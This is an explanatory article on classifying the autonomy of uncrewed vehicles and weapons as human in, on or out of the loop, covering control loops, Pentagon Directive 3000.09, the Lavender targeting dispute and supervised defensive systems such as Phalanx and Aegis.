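# Human in, on and out of the loop: classifying the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles

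## Uncrewed vehicles, their control loops and the three terms

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ship, submersible or ground vehicle with no person on board to operate it. "Unmanned" is the older term, and most people call the flying ones drones. Uncrewed vehicles range from quadcopters weighing a few hundred grams to patrol aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner, and include survey submersibles, delivery robots and armed boats. Nearly all of them still need people, such as a pilot in a ground station or a watch officer ashore with several boats on one screen. One common way to classify the vehicles is by what those people do.

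The usual classification has three categories. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine performs the function by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine performs the function and no person can, or does, intervene. The "loop" is the control loop, the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses the result. Most of the official definitions concern weapons, because armed drones made the question urgent, but the categories apply equally to steering a cargo ship.

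"Uncrewed" and "autonomous" are separate properties. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes Predator and Reaper drones, whose pilots often sit halfway around the globe. People still fly these aircraft and fire their missiles. Crewed ships, meanwhile, can carry autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun first installed on a US Navy ship in 1980 that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. For this reason the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers armed platforms with operators on board as well as remotely operated ones.

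### Teleoperation, autopilots and supervisory control

Teleoperation is the direct remote steering of a vehicle by a person. The operator watches a camera picture and moves a stick to control the vehicle's motors or control surfaces. Every correction passes through the operator's eyes and hands and through the radio link, so a delay in any of them delays the correction. Distance alone can add a considerable delay. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 36,000 kilometres up and the same distance down, which takes roughly a quarter of a second at the speed of light. The picture and the operator's command each make this trip, so the vehicle takes nearly half a second to respond to anything in front of the camera, even if the operator reacts instantly.

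An autopilot takes over the corrections. The operator enters values, such as a heading of 270 degrees and an altitude of 3,000 metres, and an onboard computer works the controls to hold them. The operator still has to enter new values when circumstances change, because a simple autopilot will hold its heading even if there is a mountain in the way.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals broader than a heading, such as searching a square of sea, or following a road and returning with a fifth of the fuel left. A computer works out the headings and handles the moment-to-moment control, while the person watches a display and can revise the goal or take over. Since the person no longer makes each correction, one person can look after several vehicles, which is much of the method's appeal. A single flight often mixes all of these methods. A pilot may leave the cruise to the autopilot, supervise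 the search pattern and then land by hand.

Writers also try to distinguish "automated" (or "automatic") from "autonomous", but they disagree about where the line runs. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted by Human Rights Watch, bases the distinction on the machine's surroundings. An automatic robot carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like an arm that paints cars in a factory. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings and uses its sensors to adjust its movements. Human Rights Watch used this test to class the Phalanx and similar defensive guns as automatic. The Navy describes the same gun as "autonomously" searching for, tracking and engaging targets. Directive 3000.09 supports the Navy's usage, since it counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human input, however simple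 its program.

The disagreement comes from two different questions. Sharkey wants to know how predictable the machine's world is, and the Pentagon wants to know what a person has left to do. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, makes the point directly: the Directive's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the weapon's technical sophistication. The loop terms work in the same way. A pressure-plate mine contains almost no technology, and yet nobody approves its explosion and nobody can stop it. (Mines fall outside the Directive's scope.)

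### The control loop and the OODA cycle

In engineering, a control loop has a desired value *r*, a sensor that measures a value *y*, a controller and something that moves. The controller computes a command *u* from the error *e = r − y*. In the simplest case *u = K × e*, where the gain *K* is a fixed number that sets how strongly the controller responds to the error.

Suppose an aircraft is meant to fly with its wings level, at a bank angle of 0 degrees, and a gust tips it to 4 degrees. The error is −4 degrees. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, by 2 degrees against the roll. If the sensor then measures 3 degrees, the controller reduces the aileron angle to 1.5 degrees. The cycle repeats many times a second until the error is almost zero. Real autopilots work on the same principle but add terms for how fast the error is changing and how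 long it has lasted.

Delay disrupts this control loop. If the measurement is half a second old, the controller corrects a tilt that may no longer exist, and the aircraft rolls too far the other way. If the gain is high, each swing is larger than the last. A small quadcopter needs hundreds of corrections a second, so no pilot could keep one level by hand over a satellite link. Designers must leave that loop to a computer, whatever they think about human control in general.

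A human in the loop must pass the command on before it reaches the motors. A human on the loop does not have to pass it on, but has a switch that can interrupt it. The human is out of the loop if there is no switch or nobody is at it. In practice, the cases can be told apart by what happens if the person does nothing. The function does not happen with a human in the loop, but it does in the other two cases. A human on the loop could have prevented it, whereas nobody could have done so with the human out of the loop.

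Military writers usually use "loop" to mean a different cycle. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Observing resembles the work of a sensor and acting that of a motor, but orienting has no real counterpart in the equation above. An autopilot subtracts one number from another, whereas a pilot who sees a truck must work out whose it is, what it is doing there and whether the expected convoy has already passed. Boyd's followers concluded that the side that completes the cycle faster leaves the enemy responding to a situation that has already changed. This gives commanders a reason to take people out of the loop, since people are usually its slowest part.

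### Several loops in one vehicle

A moving vehicle runs several control loops at once, one inside another. The innermost, stabilisation, keeps the vehicle upright or level and repeats many times a second. The next, navigation, compares the vehicle's position with its route and corrects the course over seconds. The outermost, mission planning, runs over minutes or hours, as a person or a computer compares what the vehicle has done so far with what its users want. The outer loops set the wanted values for the inner ones. The mission plan sets the route, the navigation computer turns the route into a bank angle, and the stabilising computer holds that angle, which is the *r* of the equation.

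An armed vehicle adds target selection and weapon release. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many diplomats call selecting a target and applying force to it the critical functions, and the argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about these. They fit the engineer's model of a control loop less well than steering does, because a navigation computer can correct a course error on the next pass through the loop, but a released bomb can't be recalled. Any human approval or veto therefore has to come before release. Some weapons have their own guidance loop and keep correcting their path after release, which adds another function to classify.

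Target selection can also begin well outside the vehicle. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, distinguish between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it and the use of a particular weapon. Some militaries now use software in the targeting process to recommend targets to commanders. People decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to the weapons' operators. Horowitz and Kahn rightly stress that this software is not a weapon, but it complicates the classification because a drone crew can be fully in the loop for the choice of target and still be choosing from a list that a computer compiled.

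Because an uncrewed vehicle runs many control loops at once, each classification needs to specify the function it applies to. An aircraft's operator can simultaneously be in the loop for opening fire and out of the loop for keeping the wings level.

### Where the three terms came from

"In the loop" is older than the other two phrases. Control engineers used it for a person who is part of the feedback path, such as a driver at the wheel or a pilot flying by hand. Simulator builders then adopted it for simulations with a live person at the controls. Two runs of such a simulation from identical settings can end differently, while a simulation run entirely on a computer can repeat exactly. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the phrase for people who help a computer build a model, such as by labelling examples.

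In engineering and simulation, a person "in the loop" works continuously as part of it. Writers on weapons now use the phrase more loosely. They count an operator who presses a button once to approve a strike as in the loop, even if a computer did all the flying. A teleoperator who steers the vehicle the whole way is also in the loop, in the older, stricter sense.

A 2009 US Air Force plan for uncrewed aircraft contains an early and much-quoted use of "on the loop". It says that people will increasingly "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring how the machine carries out certain decisions. Human Rights Watch quoted this passage in 2012. The loop in question is Boyd's cycle, and the plan predicts that by 2047 technology will cut the time for a full cycle to micro- or nanoseconds. Elsewhere it uses "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control.

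The planners still wanted people to be able to override the system, or change its degree of autonomy, during a mission. A person cannot veto a decision that takes a microsecond, so an override can only stop a series of decisions, not any single one. The planners also wrote that political and military leaders would have to resolve legal and ethical questions before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan after five years, but the phrase remained in use.

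All three terms appear together in Human Rights Watch's report of November 2012. The organisation presented them as a way in which people "often" divided robotic weapons, although some later accounts credit it with inventing the division. Its definitions all name the same two functions, selecting targets and delivering force. Under these definitions, a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but fires only on a human command is a human-in-the-loop weapon. Later users often kept the labels but left out the functions, and much of the confusion about the terms began with that omission.

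The authors also added a remark about supervision that exists mainly on paper. Under "fully autonomous weapons", the systems they wanted states to ban, they included weapons with nobody in the loop and also weapons with a person on the loop whose supervision is "so limited" that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. An example of how limited it can get comes from the same report. The C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, shoots down rockets and mortar shells. According to the military writer Peter W. Singer, its operator has half a second to override it, and few operators are willing to contradict the machine. (Human Rights Watch did not call the C-RAM fully autonomous, since by Sharkey's test it is an automatic weapon.)

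Thin supervision amounts to none, so a wiring diagram or the presence of a stop button is not enough to establish that a human is on the loop. The classification also depends on how much time the operator has, what the screen shows and how many other vehicles the operator is watching. Half a second is plainly too little to judge an unfamiliar target and ten minutes is probably enough, but the definition does not settle the cases in between.

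The meaning of "in the loop" is not settled either. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reported on a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without publishing it. The doctrine describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and contrasts them with future systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors. Initiating a strike is different from approving one. If software finds a truck and proposes a strike, and an officer clicks "approve", the officer is in the loop under Human Rights Watch's definition, because the weapon fires only on a human command. The answer is less clear under the new doctrine's wording, since the software arguably started the process.

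### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive has its own names for roughly the same categories. The table sets them beside the loop terms.

| Loop term | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Category in Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects targets and delivers force "only with a human command" | Semi-autonomous weapon system | "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected |
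| On the loop | Does both under the oversight of an operator "who can override the robots' actions" | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| Out of the loop | Does both "without any human input or interaction" | Autonomous weapon system | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" |

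The wording in the last column dates from January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. In October 2026, after that deadline had passed, the Council on Foreign Relations article still cited the 2023 text for the Pentagon's term.

The rows of the table do not match exactly. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the directive's first version, of 2012, included human-supervised systems in its definition of "autonomous weapon system", and the current version still does. A Phalanx with an alert operator beside it is therefore both a human-on-the-loop system and an autonomous weapon system, so a navy's "autonomous weapons" may still have people watching them. The Congressional Research Service equates the Pentagon's definition with "human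 out of the loop" and contrasts it with human-supervised systems, which is convenient shorthand but leaves out the directive's inclusion of supervised systems.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select the target, but the Department of Defense lets the weapon perform other functions, including tracking and identifying potential targets, prioritising the selected ones, homing in on them and "timing of when to fire". The human may therefore be in the loop for target selection while a computer decides when to fire, without anyone approving the shot at that moment. The category also covers "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to the target after launch. Calling semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop" without specifying which decisions the human makes wrongly implies that a human must also decide when to fire.

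The definitions also differ in that an autonomous weapon system "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended" to engage only those an operator has selected. Because the first describes an ability and the second a purpose, a single weapon can satisfy both if it is able to choose targets but its users intend to choose them themselves. In its approval process, the Pentagon classifies such a weapon by its intended modes of operation.

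Finally, an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the boundaries of such a group are uncertain. The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of target or a particular model of tank. Just Security tests the definition with a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether they are attacking the group that the commander selected or selecting targets themselves. Their classification might therefore change from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight, even though their software stays the same.

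### One aircraft, function by function

In this example, an armed, remotely piloted aircraft of the Reaper type is on patrol. Its crew sits in a ground station and communicates with it by satellite. The route is already in the aircraft's computer, and the pilot is watching the aircraft's progress on a map. The table classifies each function separately.

| Function | What the machine does | What the crew does | Category |
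|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Makes many small corrections a second | Takes no part in any single correction | Out of the loop |
| Navigation | Follows the stored route | Watches the map and can redirect the aircraft | On the loop |
| Mission planning | Calculates fuel and distance | Approves the route before it takes effect | In the loop |
| Target selection | Keeps the camera on an object | Decides whether the object is a target | In the loop |
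| Weapon release | Holds the missile until the command arrives | Gives the command | In the loop |

The last two rows are the critical functions. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the aerial drones then in operation depended on a person for the final decision to fire. This statement applies only to the bottom row, and the functions in the rows above could still have been highly automated.

If an official tells a public meeting that this aircraft "has a human in the loop", a lawyer in the audience may correctly understand that a person approves each strike. An air-safety inspector may wrongly understand that a pilot approves each change of course, when the aircraft actually turns at the next point on its route unless the pilot stops it. An opponent of the aircraft could call it "out of the loop" and cite the row on stabilisation as support. None of these people has misused the terms, but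 the official's label is incomplete because it doesn't name the function it describes.

The entries in the table depend on how finely one divides the functions. A pilot cannot veto individual aileron movements, so the pilot is out of the loop for stabilisation. If the pilot can switch the stabilising system off and fly by hand, one could reasonably say that the pilot is on the loop for the system as a whole. Both descriptions are valid as long as the speaker specifies whether the function is the individual correction or the use of the stabiliser.

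Circumstances can also change how a function is classified. If the satellite link fails, the aircraft continues along a stored route and the pilot can no longer redirect it. Navigation has then moved from on the loop to out of the loop without any change to the software. Loss of signal also mattered in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while each drone could adjust its flight path even after it lost the pilot's signal. People were therefore in the loop for choosing target groups but out of the loop for steering once the signal was lost.

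Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, object to sorting weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous and would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is. Engineers have tried to answer that question with finer scales, such as Thomas Sheridan's ten levels. But a level of autonomy still has to be given for a specific function. The patrol aircraft in the table is highly autonomous at keeping level and hardly autonomous at choosing targets, so an average of the two would not describe either function accurately.

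Real products get conflicting labels for the same reason. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which is a human in the loop. Just Security attributes the difference to a choice by the drone's makers and users, who let it do less than it could. That may well be right, but the marketing phrase may instead have referred to flying and searching, and the interview to the strike, in which case the two descriptions never conflicted. The phrase "operator on the loop" is too vague to show which explanation is correct.

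## Human in the loop, where the machine waits for approval

A human is in the loop for a function if the machine, once ready to perform it, will not do so without further input from the person, however long it waits. This test applies to each occasion separately. An operator who leaves at nine o'clock after approving every strike until noon is not in the loop for a strike at eleven, because the machine carries it out without further input from anyone.

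The phrase "however long" rules out countdowns. Suppose a screen has an "approve" button, but the vehicle proceeds anyway after 30 seconds. An operator who presses the button after ten seconds seems to be approving the action, but the vehicle would have proceeded without the press, so the operator is only on the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) ask designers whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. They also cite a 1991 aviation text that used "management by consent" for an approach that requires the pilot's involvement.

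An officer who only approves a computer's proposal is still in the loop, because the silence test does not depend on who came up with the idea. Where several people must approve in turn, the silence of any one of them stops the function.

### Steering, choosing and consenting

The oldest form of human in the loop is steering by hand. If the remote driver of a truck lets go of the controls, nobody is steering, but the truck may keep rolling. The principle that nothing happens without human input therefore applies to the function, here steering, and not to the vehicle. Designers usually add a rule for what the vehicle does when it receives no commands, such as braking or hovering on the spot.

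In another form, the machine offers options. A computer might work out three routes around a storm and keep the aircraft circling until the operator picks one. To choose sensibly, the operator must compare the routes with some attention, but will probably never think of one the computer left out.

Consenting to a single proposal requires the least from the operator. The screen shows one target, and the operator answers yes or no. Approval takes one click, whether or not the operator has studied the picture. A list of options can work the same way if the software ranks them and highlights the first.

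All of these arrangements pass the silence test, but they leave people with very different knowledge. Someone who steers a vehicle learns about its surroundings in order to avoid collisions, while someone who approves a proposal has to make a separate effort to find out whether it is a good one.

### What one approval covers

Some fire-and-forget missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly towards the target's expected position and then switch on a seeker to find it. The Department of Defense counts a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected, so the classification depends partly on how they fire it.

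Suppose an operator fires such a missile at a warship 60 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the flight takes 200 seconds. A ship moving at 15 metres a second, or about 30 knots, can travel 3 kilometres in that time, so the seeker has to search a circle of that radius. If the position report was already ten minutes old at launch, the radius grows to 12 kilometres and the area becomes 16 times as large. A ferry may well be inside it. The operator approved an attack on one particular ship, but that ship and its neighbours could move before impact. The human was in the loop for choosing the target and launching the missile, but out of the loop for homing.

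In Ukraine, jamming can stop a drone that needs a person for every step by cutting its link to the operator. The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target in the camera picture and the onboard computer steers the drone towards it for the last part of the flight. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles until it finds or receives a target), could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that most systems in Ukraine still have an operator in or on the loop, and use autonomy more for terminal guidance, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions than for selecting targets independently.

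An operator approves a drone attack on a truck just before the link fails, with the drone 500 metres from the target. At 25 metres a second, the drone needs another 20 seconds to reach the truck. In that time the soldiers in it could surrender, a civilian could walk up to it, or the tracking software could switch to a similar truck parked alongside. With a working link, the operator could steer the drone away. The operator was in the loop for target selection but can no longer withdraw the approval.

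Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and many fly for more than 20 seconds, but nobody calls them autonomous. A shell, however, lands where the gunner aimed it, while a homing drone can follow a truck into a crowded street that the operator never saw.

Operators can also approve a group of targets, as they did in Operation Spiderweb, where the drones' computer vision could identify and prioritise targets, according to Just Security. If an operator has seen six parked bombers and approves an attack on all of them, it matters little which one a drone hits first. The group itself could change, though, as with the tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

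An operator who approves an attack on an area has often seen no target. The approval covers an area on the map, a period and a description, such as "any armoured vehicle in this valley in the next hour". If a vehicle enters the valley after 40 minutes, the drone attacks it without further approval. A human was in the loop for opening the valley to attack, but not for selecting that vehicle. The Pentagon's definitions lead to the same result, because a general class of targets does not count as a specific target group. Such a weapon belongs with those that select their own targets, however carefully the operator defined the area.

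Limits on area and time still reduce the risk of surprises. The Department of Defense requires weapons to finish their engagements within a time frame and area that match the operator's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator again. An hour over empty sea carries much less risk of surprises than an hour over a motorway. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore oppose a single form of human control for every weapon and think milder control may be enough for some defensive weapons and for very limited surroundings. They are much more critical of a Dutch approach, to the extent that it leaves a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially where civilians are present.

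### Information, time and freedom to refuse

Approval is a formality if the person approving has no real chance of saying no. To have that chance, a reviewer needs, among other things, enough information to check the machine's judgement. A name and a score of 92 are not enough, because checking takes something independent, such as the original image or a second source. The Pentagon's directive calls for auditable technology and data sources, and for displays that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly show which actions are theirs and which are the system's. These rules are sensible, but an operator who fully understands the display could still know very little about the person being targeted.

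An officer's freedom to refuse a proposal depends more on the organisation than on the software. If officers must explain each refusal to a superior but can approve without comment, approving is easier. When an officer has approved a thousand proposals in a row, either the software is very good or the officer is not checking its proposals. A commander could find out which by including a few proposals that are known to be wrong.

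Time is the easiest condition to calculate. If *p* proposals arrive per hour and each takes *t* minutes to review properly, the number of reviewers needed is *p × t / 60*. Sixty proposals an hour at three minutes each require three reviewers, or four in practice, because proposals arrive in bursts and people need breaks. A single reviewer can check only 20 of the 60.

Under the silence test, the other 40 proposals must wait. The queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The reviewer can keep up by spending one minute on each proposal instead of three. Every proposal then has human approval, though the software has not changed. Experiments on automation bias and the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988, suggest that even enough time does not guarantee good reviews.

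According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People then validate the targets and allocate munitions. The article warns that such safeguards may survive only "in name", because exhausted analysts end up approving recommendations that they cannot meaningfully reassess.

The article's warning is plausible, but the volume alone does not prove it. Reviewing 12,000 targets a week at three minutes each would take 600 hours of work, or 15 people working 40 hours each, which an army at war can presumably find. At half an hour each, it would take 150 people. The article doesn't report how many people validate the targets, how long they take or how often they reject one, and we would need these numbers to judge whether the approval is real.

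### The dispute over Lavender

There is more testimony about Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Lavender is not a vehicle, but its users face the same decision as a drone crew that receives proposed targets from a computer. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that officers had sweeping permission to adopt its lists, and that the army did not require them to check the software's reasons or the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, although the officers knew the software was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

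If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male catches almost none of these mistakes, because a man marked wrongly still passes. In *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, Meyer (2024) summarises the officers' account that the software's training data even included some civil defence workers. A reviewer who looks only for a man's name or voice cannot notice that sort of error.

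The 20-second reviews are hard to explain by workload alone. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who handled "dozens of them every day" and saw himself as no more than "a stamp of approval". Reviewing three dozen targets would take 12 minutes at 20 seconds each and under two hours at three minutes each, which is still a manageable part of a working day. Officers surely had other duties, but if the testimony is accurate, the reviews were short largely because of what the army asked for.

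The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published in full by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They deny using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives and say their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A longer IDF explanation (2024, updated October 2026) adds that a person's presence in Lavender is not enough to identify them as a target. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

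The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham made with Rachel Szor from interviews with 24 anonymous people. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an Israeli military source objected that such witnesses usually know only the intelligence stage, which is followed by planning, legal review, the commander's authorisation and possibly a reassessment based on real-time information. The commander can approve a strike, reject it or send it back. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* also criticised the film for not independently verifying the testimony, and noted that the interviewees cover many different subjects, so their number does not corroborate any one claim.

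Much of the testimony and the military's reply could both be true, since the officers describe what they did and the IDF mostly describes what its rules require. The military's best argument is the later stages, but they help only if someone there checks again who the target is. The military source says that legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan, which would be a second check. If they accept the identification and only weigh the choice of bomb against the number of neighbours, a mistaken identification will pass through every stage. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, says the claims can't be fully judged without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to speed over accuracy. The testimony shows that very short approvals are a real danger, but not how common they were.

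On both accounts, a human was in the loop, since nobody claims that bombs would have fallen without an officer's approval. The two sides disagree about how much information and time the officers had and how willing they were to refuse, which the category "human in the loop" doesn't cover.

Another criticism applies even if each review is careful. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that a signature on each strike is a poor guide to the overall scale of killing when software supplies targets by the thousand. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 18 an hour. His article is a polemic, and the figure covers all targets, not just Lavender's. But he is right that a person who approves strikes one at a time has no say over how many there will be.

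### Humanwashing and the value of imperfect approval

Wilson and colleagues coined "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the use of phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They mostly discuss decision-making software in fields such as health care and finance, but defence officials offer similar assurances. Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) criticises US officials for repeatedly saying that a human in the loop is Pentagon policy, which it has never been. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard that can permit autonomous weapons.

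Wilson and colleagues also object to the metaphor of a loop. A remotely controlled robot has a loop, but a decision about a loan has no comparable feedback. For uncrewed vehicles, their objection is therefore weak when applied to steering by hand. It is stronger when applied to approving targets, because the officer may see a recommendation once and never learn whether it was correct.

Their evidence comes from a survey of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding a human made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than the humans, but the combination gained when the AI was not better. The finding therefore supports human approval of strikes wherever trained people still judge targets better than software does,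 though it suggests that the accuracy case for approval will weaken as the software improves.

Requiring human approval has some benefits even when the approver is careless. If the link fails, the ground station is destroyed or the operator falls asleep, no new strike begins. Approval also limits the pace of strikes to at most 180 an hour for one person spending 20 seconds on each. That rate is alarming, but a software fault could launch everything at once. A named person also makes each decision, although The Cipher Brief reasonably argues that accountability can't rest on "an operator's final click under fire" and must be part of the whole process.

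An imperfect reviewer can still catch some mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrong, and a hurried reviewer notices a third of the errors. Then 67 wrong strikes go ahead instead of 100. But if the reviewer's presence persuades commanders to accept cheaper software that is wrong 200 times in 1,000, the same reviewer lets 133 errors through, more than the better software would have made unchecked. Wilson and colleagues cite the scholar Ben Green for this concern that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms. Weak approval is therefore worth adding to software that is already acceptable, but using it to justify unacceptable software is dangerous.

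The Cipher Brief would reserve human approval for rare, high-stakes decisions where a reviewer has time to look at the evidence. Shooting down a wave of incoming drones requires many quick decisions. Waiting for approval of each shot could lead to more deaths than it prevents, and Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor drone to attack without that approval.

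## Human on the loop, where the machine acts unless stopped

Whether the human is on or out of the loop, the machine acts if the human does nothing. The human is on the loop only if an attentive person who objected could have stopped the action in time.

Whether a human is on the loop depends on the person as well as the machine. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, illustrates this with a household thermostat, which runs unsupervised while its owner is out. If the owner can monitor and adjust it from a smartphone, it is supervised, but only while the owner is looking. Similarly, when a drone operator leaves the console, there is no longer a human on the loop, even though the software hasn't changed.

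### Consent and exception

In management by exception, the counterpart of management by consent, the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. Some systems offer both. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System combines a ship's sensor readings, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them. According to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system either recommends engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons or launches decoys itself.

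The two modes use the same sensors and face the same threats, but they differ in what can happen when the operator looks away. A system waiting for consent may let a missile hit the ship, while one in automatic mode may fire at something harmless. Commanders choose a mode partly by deciding which error they would rather risk.

Management by exception saves the most work when mistakes are easy to spot, such as a boat leaving its search area on the map. If a system takes 200 actions in a shift and four are wrong, an operator working by consent has to answer 200 times, while a supervisor managing by exception has to press "stop" only four times. But the supervisor still has to examine all 200 actions to find those four.

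### Vetoing one action and halting the next

A veto cancels an action before it happens, while a halt ends a series of actions already under way. Writers tend not to distinguish the two. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017), for example, says the supervisor can "veto or stop" the machine's operation. The difference matters because a halt may come too late to protect the first wrong target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) acknowledges that supervisors of fast defensive weapons may be unable to prevent an inappropriate engagement, although they can keep the system from continuing.

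Suppose an automatic gun that engages a new target every five seconds starts firing at friendly drones. It will have engaged two of them if a supervisor stops it eight seconds after the first shot, and 12 if the supervisor takes a minute and the gun has enough ammunition.

Scharre calls the harm that a failing system can do before someone corrects it its "damage potential". It grows with the delay before correction, the speed of the engagements, the ammunition on board and the weapon's range. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of weapons has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. The ability to halt a weapon is therefore good protection when the weapon is slow and has little ammunition. A loitering munition destroys itself in its only attack, leaving no later action to halt, so its supervisor needs to be able to veto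 the attack before it begins.

### The automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis

The standard examples of the category are weapons that defend crewed ships. In the Phalanx gun's manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator must fire the gun. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the whole sequence from search to kill. The operator can still disengage a target with a manual override, according to another training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*.

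Aegis is a much larger system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its operators control the automation through "doctrine statements", which *Fire Control Systems*, also a training text, describes as settings that define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. For example, a statement might cover any contact that approaches from the east, below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. When a contact meets the conditions, the system acts without a further order.

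| System and mode | What the machine does | What the operator can do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Finds the threat and recommends firing | Fire or hold fire | The gun does not fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Finds the threat and fires | Override the engagement | The gun fires |
| Ship Self-Defense System, recommending | Ranks threats and recommends weapons | Accept or ignore the recommendation | No weapon fires |
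| Ship Self-Defense System, automatic | Fires weapons or launches decoys | Watch and intervene | The weapons fire |
| Aegis, with an automatic firing statement active | Engages contacts that meet the conditions | Change the statement beforehand, or halt the system | The missiles launch |

An Aegis operator's most important decision may come hours before an attack, when setting the conditions under which the system will fire. Those conditions could be broad enough to cover an airliner or narrow enough to miss a missile. The person at the screen then has to judge whether they still suit what the radar has found. Writing the conditions does not by itself put anyone on the loop, since people also write the target criteria for weapons they cannot stop after launch.

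A single label for a weapon system can mislead because its modes differ in autonomy. Nahavandi classes the land-based Patriot missile system as human in the loop, while Scharre and Horowitz class it as human on the loop. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, avoids the problem by saying that "under defined conditions" Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can select and engage targets without a trigger pull for each shot.

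Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such supervised defences or were developing them. They explain that people could not approve each engagement fast enough to defend effectively against a rapid barrage. They also list features that make the arrangement easier to accept. The weapons defend places with people in them, they target missiles, rockets and aircraft instead of people, and their controllers watch in real time. The controllers are also on the same ship or base as the weapons, so they can override the hardware directly if the software fails or is hacked.

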